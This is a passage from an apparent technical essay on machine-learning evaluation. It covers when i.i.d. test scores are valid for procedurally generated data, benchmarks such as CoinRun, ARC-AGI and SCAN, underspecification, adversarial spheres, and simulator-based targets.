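where $R_N$ is the model's error rate on the whole population, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its penalties there, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a record's penalty and its presence in the sample. Suppose a model errs on 5% of a million records and the sample contains 10,000 of them. If the draw is random, $\rho$ is typically about 0.001 in size and the score is off by about 0.22 points, the same as the binomial figure in the last section. If errors are slightly more likely to end up in the sample, so that $\rho$ is 0.01, the score is off by 2.2 points. The sample alone gives no way to estimate $\rho$, which depends on how someone drew it.

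Höltgen and Williamson make an exception for gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators (programs that produce sequences of numbers with no apparent pattern), where they accept that a data-generating distribution can be a useful idealisation. Following the philosopher Michael Strevens, they explain that the odds in gambling stay much the same when a player learns more about the situation. They also note that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon beat casinos at roulette with hand-made devices, so this stability has limits. Similarly, anyone who knows a pseudo-random generator's starting number, called the seed, can work out every number that follows. But a model that receives only the finished puzzles or images has no practical way to do this.

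### The generator as the target population

A program that makes data from pseudo-random numbers falls under this exception, and the guarantee applies whether we treat the data as coming from a distribution or from a finite population. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program builds each level from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. There are $2^{32}$ seeds, so the population is a list of about 4.3 billion levels, and picking seeds at random gives each entry the same chance of being chosen.

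Because testers can read the program that generates the data, they can also calculate how much the test differs from the target, which they could only guess with natural data. Each CoinRun level has a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability. If a tester cares only about the hardest levels, these are three times as common in the target as in an ordinary test, so the factor $B$ from the last section is 3. An agent (a model that chooses actions) that fails on 2% of ordinary levels therefore fails on at most 6% of the hardest. If the tester needs a more precise figure, they can generate as many hard levels as necessary and test the agent on those.

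Easily generated test items matter most for claims about rare failures. A classifier that handles a thousand items a second completes the three million trials needed to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million in 50 minutes. Labels can also be easy to produce. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model writes programs that each produce problems of one type and a verifier, which checks any proposed answer. The same verifier works for every problem of its type, including problems with several correct answers. A bug in the verifier could mislabel thousands of items, but fixing it corrects them all at once. Developers also never need to reuse a test set, because they can generate a new one.

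### What the four main kinds of artificial data represent

All this concerns the generator's own output, which is not always what people want to know about.

For procedural puzzles and game levels, the program that generates the test data often also defines the target distribution, so the i.i.d. assumption holds by construction. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 generators with verifiers and adjustable difficulty, in subjects such as algebra, logic and graph theory. An i.i.d. test on one of the graph problems measures performance on that problem at that difficulty setting. If a developer quotes the score as evidence of "reasoning", the target becomes a far larger set of problems, and nobody has written a program that defines that set.

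The target of a physical simulator is usually the physical world. A robot that has learned to grasp simulated cups must eventually grasp real ones, and an i.i.d. test in the simulator estimates only its success in the simulator. Roboticists often vary the appearance of simulated scenes at random, hoping that the real world will fall within the range of variation, but they can't tell from a score on held-out simulated scenes whether it does. When an engineer trains a fast network to replace a slow simulation of airflow over a wing, however, the target is the simulator's output.

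A template is a text with gaps that a program can fill in millions of ways, such as "Anna has … apples and gives … of them to …". GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, is made this way. Sometimes the target is just the template, for instance when an insurer wants a model to read its own standard claim form. More often the target is every problem of that type, however people word it, and then a million items from 50 templates are a sample of only 50 wordings.

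The last kind consists of samples from a trained generative model. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, made six million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An image generator that had learned from CIFAR-10 produced them, and a classifier with an accuracy of 98.5% supplied the labels. To find out how close the result, CIFAR-5m, was to the original, they trained two types of network on 50,000 images from each collection and tested them on both:

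| Network | Training images | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-5m | 11.0% | 10.6% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-5m | 8.8% | 9.7% |

For the networks that learned from artificial images, the i.i.d. test error was within a point of the error on real photographs. For the others, the two errors differed by 4.6 and 5.9 points. By the bound in the last section, the total variation distance between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-5m is therefore at least about 0.06. Nakkiran and colleagues consider the collections "close for research purposes", which is reasonable for the question they studied. But a six-point gap is over three times the difference between the two networks in the CIFAR-10 rows, so it would be risky to estimate a good classifier's error on photographs from its error on the artificial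 images.

### Adding two numbers

Even if the generator's output is the target, it matters whether the target includes items that the model has met before. Consider a generator that picks two whole numbers from 0 to 99 at random and asks for their sum. It has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible items. A developer takes 8,000 random draws for training, so some items turn up more than once and others never. The chance that a particular item never turns up is

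$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{8{,}000} \approx e^{-0.8} \approx 0.45.$$

The training data therefore contain about 55% of all the sums, and about 55% of fresh test draws will be sums that appeared in training.

This is contamination by the usual definition, but the test is still i.i.d. because the generator draws every test item independently from the same distribution as before. If the model will be used to answer questions from this generator, 55% of those questions will be familiar too, so the score should include answers the model remembers.

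A model that stores its training items in a table and can't answer anything else scores about 55%. A second model has the same table but also uses the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, so it can answer 58 + 17 if it has stored 17 + 58, and it scores about 80%. A third model can add, and scores 100%. On the sums missing from the training data, the three models score 0%, about 55% and 100%.

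Someone who wants to know about unseen sums has a different target, the roughly 4,500 items missing from the training set. The developer can estimate performance on these simply by scoring the test items that do not appear in the training set separately. Alternatively, the developer can shuffle the list of 10,000 items, train on the first 8,000 and test on the other 2,000, so that no item occurs in both sets. This is the finite-population setting, for which Höltgen and Williamson prove separate bounds for the error on the whole list and the error on the items outside the sample.

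As the list grows, the difference between these targets disappears. With numbers up to 999,999 there are a trillion possible items, and 8,000 draws cover less than one in a hundred million of them, so stored answers add almost nothing to the score. But the longer list also changes the target. Nine tenths of the numbers from 0 to 999,999 have six digits, and only one item in a hundred million has both numbers below 100. A test with a million items would almost certainly include none of these small sums, so it would not detect a model that gets them all wrong. The phrase "addition problems" therefore describes the target only loosely, and the precise description is the line of code that picks the numbers.

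### How generated data stop being i.i.d.

Generating data with a program does not guarantee that the draws are independent or that the training and test distributions match. The simplest mistake is to reuse a seed. If the test script starts from the same seed as the training script, the test set is a copy of the training data. If eight computers share the work and all start from the same seed, every item occurs eight times.

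If a generator picks a template afresh for every item, the items are independent draws from its output. But if the target includes other wordings, 10,000 problems from 50 templates form 50 clusters of 200. With a correlation of 0.2 between penalties on problems from the same template, they give about as much information as 245 independent problems. Shared names, objects or background pictures can have the same effect. A random split hides this problem, as it did with the sea-floor readings, so a developer who wants to measure performance on new wordings has to keep whole templates out of training.

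Developers often filter their data after generating them. This is harmless if they apply the same rule to each item separately in both splits, since the result is an i.i.d. sample from a narrower distribution. Filtering creates a distribution shift if they delete every test item that an earlier model could solve but leave the training data unchanged. Removing near-duplicates makes the items dependent, because whether one stays depends on the others, but the effect is slight if duplicates are rare.

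Even a harmless filter changes what the score measures. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games built in the style of CoinRun. They believe that over 99% of the levels can be solved, but a few may be impossible. Removing the impossible ones would raise every agent's score without making any agent better.

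The generator can change between the splits, by accident in a software update or on purpose. Researchers who use compositional splits, for example, keep certain combinations of familiar parts out of training. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tested them on harder ones, which made the test o.o.d. even though one program generated all the levels.

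Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has many parts that can change like this. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its choices turn into actions, how the environment responds, and what earns a reward. They found that methods rank differently depending on which part changes, so success under one shift doesn't show that a method is robust in general.

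The i.i.d. assumption is especially easy to break when a language model generates the data. If a developer asks for a hundred puzzles in a single conversation, each time showing the model the earlier puzzles and asking for something different, every puzzle depends on those before it. The early puzzles are likely to be of common types and the late ones more unusual, so a training set made of the first 80 and a test set made of the last 20 would then have different distributions. Separate conversations with an identical prompt give independent draws, though many of these may be nearly the same. *ReSyn* avoids part of the problem by having the language model write only the programs, which then use ordinary random numbers to produce the individual items. The items from one program can be independent, but a claim about new types of problem still depends on how many programs there are and how the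 language model produced them.

### Experiments with unlimited data

Before CoinRun, researchers in reinforcement learning commonly tested agents on the same levels they had used for training, which is not even an i.i.d. test. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. They then measured how often each agent completed its training levels and new levels from the same program, over 10,000 attempts. They did this with a small network and a larger one, and repeated everything five times. The table gives the average percentage of levels completed:

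| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones, and an i.i.d. test was enough to reveal this gap. When the supply of levels is unlimited, almost every training level is new to the agent when it gets there, so the training score is also a test score. In the last row, the training and test scores nearly match. That agent played about two million levels, so a randomly seeded test level had about a 1 in 2,100 chance of being one it had already played.

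How many levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, the gap was still more than five points after training on 32,000 mazes and had disappeared at 128,000. In Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

Wibowo and colleagues cite work by Cobbe's group as research on o.o.d. generalization. This makes sense if the training distribution is the finite set of levels an agent trained on, since the generator's full output is a different distribution. But by that standard nearly every held-out test would be o.o.d., because a finite training set almost never has exactly the same distribution as its source.

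In one Procgen experiment, a poor sampling scheme limited agents to about twenty levels, although the program could generate a practically endless variety. Cobbe and colleagues made the agents play the levels in a fixed order. An agent began every attempt on the first level, moved on only after completing a level, and started again after any failure, so it rarely got past the twentieth. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

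*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that purely procedural benchmarks are a poor way to make progress on getting agents to cope with new situations. One difficulty is that a seed is an arbitrary number, so a researcher can use new seeds to generate new levels but can't choose what is new about them. Finding out why an agent fails requires changing the obstacles or the colours one at a time. This is a good reason to give generators more controls, but it doesn't make the score a less accurate measure of performance on the generator's own levels.

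Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi used CIFAR-5m to test how much it matters that developers normally show a network the same images many times. They trained each network twice for the same number of steps, once on 50,000 images shown 100 times each and once on five million images shown once each. They compared the two versions by "soft error", which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The soft errors were close, often within 3 points across 500 randomly chosen network designs.

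The difference was larger with small training sets. This is consistent with the CoinRun results, where agents that reused 100 levels did at least 23 points worse on new levels than agents with an unlimited supply. The difference was also larger when the researchers did not randomly crop and flip the images during training. Even where the two versions of a network had matching soft errors, they differed drastically in test loss, another measure of performance.

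These experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and the networks were small by current standards. Since then, procedural generation has become a way to train language models to reason. Stojanovski and colleagues designed their generators for reinforcement learning, with the verifier's result as the reward. *Reasoning Core* (2026) instead evaluates broad collections of generators as a source of answers for a model to learn from before any reinforcement learning. If a developer trains a model on one of these generators, fresh items from the same generator with the same settings are an i.i.d. test. If the training data is undisclosed, an outsider can't tell whether those items are an i.i.d. or an o.o.d. test.

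### Puzzles without a generator

The ARC-AGI puzzles show how hard it is to match training and test sets when people write the items by hand. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. No program defines the population of puzzles, so the ARC Prize organisers have had to find other ways to make their sets comparable.

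Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2* that scores on the first version of the benchmark were hard to interpret because its public evaluation set was generally easier than its private one. For the second version, they tested candidate puzzles on 407 people. They then sorted the puzzles into a public set, a private set and a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, with 120 puzzles in each, so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between sets. If they judged that a single program would probably solve two puzzles, they treated one as redundant.

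The public training set was not part of this matching and received the puzzles that most people found easy. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reports that it has 1,000 puzzles, while *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists only 400, all from the first version. Each evaluation set is an o.o.d. test for a system that learns from the training set.

The three evaluation sets are matched in difficulty for people, which is much weaker than being random samples from one population. Chollet and colleagues preferred new puzzles for the private sets and left already published ones in the public set. Sets that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for a program, especially one trained on the published puzzles. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports a system that solved 76.1% of the public set and 72.9% of the semi-private one. Such close scores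 are what one would expect from well-matched sets, but with 120 puzzles in each, the difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Extra restrictions also reduced the system's accuracy in the semi-private run, and Land advises caution in comparing the two scores.

For the third version, the ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made the sets differ. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small games without instructions, 25 of them public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

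The foundation argues that developers can now have a language model write millions of lookalike puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. If the hidden test has the same distribution as the public puzzles, this training will cover nearly everything in it. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3, a Google model, used ARC's own code for the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This suggests that the model had seen a good deal of ARC data, but it doesn't show that anyone had trained it on millions of lookalikes.

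The foundation also hired researchers to write support software to help language models play three of the public games, and then tried the software on the rest of the public set. With one program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three, which suggests that success on familiar games carries over to some unfamiliar games but not others. The foundation's conclusion that it does not carry over seems too broad.

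The foundation wants to measure how well AI systems handle problems nobody has prepared them for. More games like the public ones would be the wrong sample for this, just as sums from the training data are the wrong sample for measuring performance on unseen sums. We can draw at random from a list of the unseen sums, but there is no list of all the problems a system might be unprepared for. The 55 games in each private set are a sample of what one studio thought of building. Even if we treat them as independent draws from the studio's ideas, Hoeffding's margin for the average score is about 18 points.

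## What an i.i.d. score leaves undetermined

The complaint that a good score is poor evidence of ability remains even when the data are perfectly i.i.d., because many different rules can earn the same score. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A model scores well on examples drawn from a distribution $P$.
2. Many different rules would score about equally well on $P$.
3. Some of these rules disagree about inputs that $P$ rarely or never produces.
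4. A model has the ability in question only if its rule also gives right answers to some of those inputs.
5. Therefore the score does not show that the model has the ability.

If any rule counts, many rules trivially share a score. For example, we can take a perfect bird classifier and reverse its answer for a photograph that no camera will ever take, without changing its score. The claim becomes interesting if ordinary training produces such rules, which is an empirical question.

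The premise about ability concerns what people mean by words like "adds" or "recognises birds". Someone who says that a child can add expects the child to manage 104 + 7, even if every exercise in the child's textbook used numbers below 100. Without this premise, the argument shows only that a model might do badly on some other distribution, which defenders of i.i.d. tests never denied. If we accept the premise, concluding that a model has an ability because it performs well on this distribution requires a separate inference, which the mathematics of sampling does not support.

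### Fifty networks with one score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces different rules with equal scores. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out i.i.d. data.

In one of their experiments, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies had the same design, data and settings, and differed only in the random seed. The researchers did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from another image collection, varying only the last stage of training. They then tested every copy on the ordinary ImageNet test images, on corrupted versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, a set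 of photographs that show familiar kinds of object in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
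| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The lower averages are the usual effect of distribution shift, but the argument depends on the spread. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the 50 accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies were about ten points apart on pixelated images. The researchers found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on corrupted ones, so an engineer who wanted a copy that handles pixelated images well and chose the one with the best i.i.d. score might as well have chosen at random.

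The spread was much smaller for altered brightness and for ObjectNet, so a procedure can be much more underspecified for some kinds of shift than for others.

On average, two copies of ResNet-50 also gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary test images, although their total scores were nearly the same. Models with equal scores can therefore treat individual cases differently, even on the target population. This hardly matters for sorting holiday photographs, but it could matter a good deal to a patient if the reading of their scan depends on the random seed.

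Another experiment from the same paper comes closer to showing that the copies used different rules. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' ratings all had correlations with human judgements between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured whether each version rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or to the one about a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession, taken from American employment statistics, was about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others with practically the same score.

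In a different kind of failure, the intended rule would get a *worse* i.i.d. score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would lose accuracy on such data, though it could still be more useful. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) collects similar medical cases, including X-ray classifiers that relied on signs of a hospital's practices instead of signs of the disease. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, the intended rule scores as well as the alternatives, as shape and location did for the stars and moons.

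### New combinations from one grammar

Experiments on invented languages show that a tidy artificial dataset leaves at least as much room for rival rules as photographs of the messy real world do.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands generated by a small grammar. Each command translates into exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, and trained each configuration five times.

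Trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best configuration translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still translated about 93% of the others correctly, so the high score did not depend on storing nearly the whole language.

Lake and Baroni then split the same commands in other ways. When the training set contained only commands that need at most 22 actions, the best configuration correctly translated 20.8% of the commands that need more. In another split, the training set included every command built from "walk", "run" and "look", but "jump" appeared only as a command by itself. The networks then had to translate commands such as "jump twice", and the best accuracy was 1.2%. Adding 32 combinations with "jump" to the training data raised it to 88.4%, so the networks could learn how "jump" combines, but they needed many more examples than a person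 would.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses a similar approach with a grammar that covers more of English. The task is to turn a sentence into a formula that states its meaning. Kim and Linzen drew 30,000 sentences from the grammar and kept 3,000 of them for an i.i.d. test. They used separate grammars to produce 21,000 sentences of kinds that the training set systematically lacked. For example, a network might see "hedgehog" in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and then have to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". Three types of network averaged 96% to 99% on the i.i.d. test and 16% to 35% on the new sentences. When runs of one network differed only in the seed, their scores on the new sentences had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. This is another example of underspecification, here with data from a known program.

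In both datasets, the training distribution assigns zero probability to the items in the shifted test, so a model with a perfect i.i.d. score could in principle get any score on those items.

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to adjust how much a test set differs from the training set. Its dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films, each with a matching database query. A program builds every question by applying rules and records which ones it used, so the researchers could search for splits in which the training and test sets use the individual rules about equally often but combine them as differently as possible. Training might include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test "Who produced Inception?". On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in combinations is 0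 for a random split and about 0.7 for the most demanding splits. Accuracy fell steeply as this difference grew. Networks from 2021 that answered nearly every question in a random split averaged about 20% on the demanding splits.

However, a low score on such a split does not always show that a network lacks the ability. COGS was meant to test whether models grasp meanings, but *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that three incidental details of its formulas greatly affect scores. The longer commands in SCAN also test whether a network ends its answer at the right point. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct length of each answer, the best accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

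A high score on a shifted split also doesn't show which rule a network follows. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a response to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN "does not necessarily test for strong generalization". Lake and Baroni's own results include an example. When they withheld combinations of "turn left" instead of "jump", the networks got about 90% of them right. But one network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" and failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined something to a plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". Nobody who had learned what "and" and "turn left" mean would make these mistakes, so the network had reached a good o.o.d. score some other way.

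All these results come from small networks, most of them trained only on the dataset in question, so they do not show how the large language models of 2025 and 2026 would perform. Those models are trained on enormous amounts of text, and SCAN, COGS and CFQ have been public for years. Leaving "jump twice" out of a prompt does not remove it from the model's training data, so the split no longer tests what Lake and Baroni designed it to test.

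### Choosing between models with perfect scores

Developers use held-out data to choose between models as well as to judge the final one. They commonly set aside part of the data as a validation set, compare candidates on it, and often stop training when the score on it stops improving. If the validation set is i.i.d. but the developer wants a model that copes with new combinations, this procedure can select a model that handles them badly.

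Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, showed how badly. They worked with Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A Transformer represents each word and its position as lists of numbers and adds the two lists together. The researchers trained three versions that scaled these lists differently, with five runs of each, and compared them on COGS:

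| Scaling | i.i.d. validation accuracy | Accuracy on new kinds of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Words scaled up | 100% | 78% |
| No scaling | 100% | 62% |
| Positions scaled down | 100% | 80% |

An i.i.d. validation set, even a larger one, could not have helped anyone choose between these versions. Testing on a million more generated sentences might reveal that one version fails twice and another three times, but there is no reason to think this would predict the difference in the last column.

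Early stopping reduced accuracy more. Kim and Linzen had ended training when the i.i.d. validation score stopped improving, and their Transformer reached 35% accuracy on the new sentences. When Csordás and colleagues removed only this rule from the original program, accuracy rose to 65%. Further changes raised it to 81%. During the extra training, the i.i.d. score could barely improve, but the network became much better at sentences unlike those it had seen.

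Critics of i.i.d. testing can take this as support, but it also counts against some of their own conclusions. Kim and Linzen had concluded that the models they tested could not reach high accuracy on the new sentences, but much of the failure turned out to come from how they had trained the Transformer. The improved networks also got every command right on a version of SCAN whose training examples had at most 26 actions. They still got only 20% right on Lake and Baroni's original length split, where 80% of the test commands contain combinations missing from training.

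Csordás and colleagues recommend that each dataset include a shifted validation set, warning that developers without a suitable one may end up tuning on the test set itself. The CFQ paper had argued that developers should tune their models only on i.i.d. data, even though CFQ has a shifted validation set. The disagreement is about what the shifted test is for. If it is meant to show how a model handles combinations it was not prepared for, tuning on similar combinations defeats that purpose. If the developer knows which new combinations will occur in use, it is reasonable to tune on them.

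None of this is a problem for a developer whose target is the main COGS grammar, because the three versions are equally good for that purpose.

### Errors close to almost every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found failures inside the training distribution, whereas the failures in the language experiments lay outside it. Their paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, was first known as "Adversarial Spheres".

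An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. To study why such inputs exist, Gilmer and colleagues chose a distribution they could describe completely. It consists of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A program picks one of the spheres with equal probability, then a random point on its surface, and the model must decide which sphere the point is on. The correct rule is to measure the point's distance from the centre.

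A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. By the rule of three for trials without a failure, its error rate is below about 1.5 in ten million with 95% confidence.

The researchers then searched for errors. Starting from a random point, a program took small steps in whichever direction made the network less sure of the right answer. After each step it returned the point to the same sphere, so the correct answer never changed and the generator could have produced the altered point. On the inner sphere, the nearest error found this way was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Almost every point had an error much closer to it than any other point in a large sample.

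It seems impossible for errors to be so rare and yet so close to everything, but the geometry of high-dimensional spheres explains it. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error, whatever the model. Let $\mu$ be the error rate on the inner sphere, $n$ the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. For small $\mu$ and large $n$, the average distance $d$ is at most roughly

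$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The proof starts from a known theorem that, of all regions covering a given share of a sphere's surface, a cap, like the area around the North Pole on a globe, is on average farthest from the other points. The best case is therefore a model that makes all its errors in one cap. When the number of dimensions $n$ is large, nearly all the surface lies close to the equator, because each coordinate of a random point is close to a normal variable with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. A cap that holds 1% of the surface must extend down to a height of about $2.33/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.10 in 500 dimensions, so a typical point near the equator is only about 0.10 from the cap. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the average distance to a cap with 1% of the surface is about 1.2.

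Moving the errors farther away requires a much lower error rate. In 500 dimensions, a model must cut its error rate from one in a hundred to less than two in a million to roughly double the distance, from 0.10 to 0.21. At an error rate of one in ten million, the distance can be at most 0.23, and the network's 0.18 is not far below that.

The theorem applies only to models that make some errors. When Gilmer and colleagues gave unlimited data to a simpler network whose design suited the problem, it found a perfect solution, which left no errors near any input. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that uses a modest amount of data to produce a nearly perfect classifier for two such spheres, even against adversarial inputs.

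The result also depends on the shape of the data. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an imaginary set of errors that covers 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, far closer than geometry requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, concludes that the sphere bound by itself probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

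The spheres also show how little a score can reveal about a model's rule. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that, in 2,000 dimensions, a rule that ignores 62% of the coordinates can have an error rate of about one in $10^{14}$. No feasible random test could distinguish such a rule from one that actually measures the distance from the centre.

### Whether these findings count against the score

If the target is the generator's own output and nobody picks inputs to cause failures, none of these findings shows that an i.i.d. score is wrong. The networks translated 99.8% of randomly chosen SCAN commands, and errors on the two spheres are rarer than about 1.5 in ten million. D'Amour and colleagues describe an i.i.d. test as the basis for a "contract" about a model's average performance on future data from the same distribution. Their stress tests don't break that contract, because they use other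 distributions. The search for errors on the spheres also changes the target, because it focuses almost entirely on points that the generator would almost never pick.

Lake and Baroni anticipated this reply, granting that their results could be seen as "a trivial confirmation" of the principle that training and test data should share a distribution. They answer that people have no trouble with such cases, and that the training commands contain all the evidence needed to work out the rules. They also point out that the training and test commands look much more alike when described by their rules than by their words. The shift would hardly affect a learner that treats "jump" as one more verb, to which "twice" applies in the usual way.

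This answer is a convincing criticism of the networks, but not of the score. Lake and Baroni were interested in SCAN commands only as a way to find out whether networks learn rules as people do, and the random split was the wrong test for that question. The defence of i.i.d. scores therefore succeeds, but an accurate score for the generator's output can still be of no interest to the people who built the generator.

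Many claims about ability can be restated as claims about a population. If "can use a new verb" means succeeding on commands with a verb that appeared only by itself in training, such as "jump", then the target population is the commands that combine "jump" with other words, and a random sample of them is a representative test. The ordinary guarantee applies to that sample, and the networks fail on it. The original argument then becomes a reminder to sample from the population that the claim is about, and no longer concerns a gap between scores and abilities.

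An i.i.d. score can't settle claims about mechanism. A rule that ignores most of the coordinates can be right practically every time, so a high score doesn't establish that a network measures the distance from the centre. Researchers need other evidence, such as the network's internal workings or the pattern of its errors. The network that couldn't "jump right and turn left" had a respectable-looking score of about 90%, but the pattern of its errors revealed the problem.

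### When a simulator stands in for the world

The reply holds only if the generator is the target. It doesn't apply when an engineer trains a robot in simulation for use in a real factory, because the target is then the factory.

The total variation bound rarely helps here. As with the date-stamped photographs, a small but constant difference between simulated and real images, such as in their shading, is enough to make the bound useless. Nothing in the simulator penalises a rule that relies on the shading, so underspecification is a serious worry.

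D'Amour and colleagues report a medical case with the same structure, where the change is to a new type of camera rather than to the real world. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Chance produces more variation in small sets, and the new camera's set had only 287 images against 3,712 in the standard one, but a statistical test suggested that chance alone was an unlikely explanation ($p = 0.007$). Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new one.

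The simulator itself can be underspecified as well. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns. $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and $D$ is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

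$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

Data from the early weeks determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Suppose that the rate is 0.1 per day. One possibility is that $D$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 1.1, and another is that $D$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.15. The two versions fit the early weeks equally well, and if we hold out some of those days at random as a test, they predict them equally well too. The height of the peak, however, depends on the product $R_0 = \beta D$, the number of people whom one patient infects at the start. The largest share of the population infected at one time is

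$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0},$$

which is about 0.4% for the first pair of values and 30% for the second. In a city of a million people, that is the difference between 4,300 patients and 300,000.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this model, so the equations were correct by construction. The problem arose because the early weeks are not a representative sample of a whole epidemic. For simulated epidemics, this could be fixed by running the program many times and testing on complete runs. But a real epidemic has only one run, and the later part hasn't happened yet. Epidemiologists therefore use information besides the case counts. Studies of how long patients carry the virus help determine $D$, and surveys of how often people meet help determine $\beta$.

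An engineer who adjusts a simulator until it matches measurements of a real robot faces the same difficulty. Several settings for friction and weight may match the measurements equally well, and a controller with a perfect score under one setting may drop things under another. Measuring the friction directly can rule out some settings, much as patient studies do for $D$.

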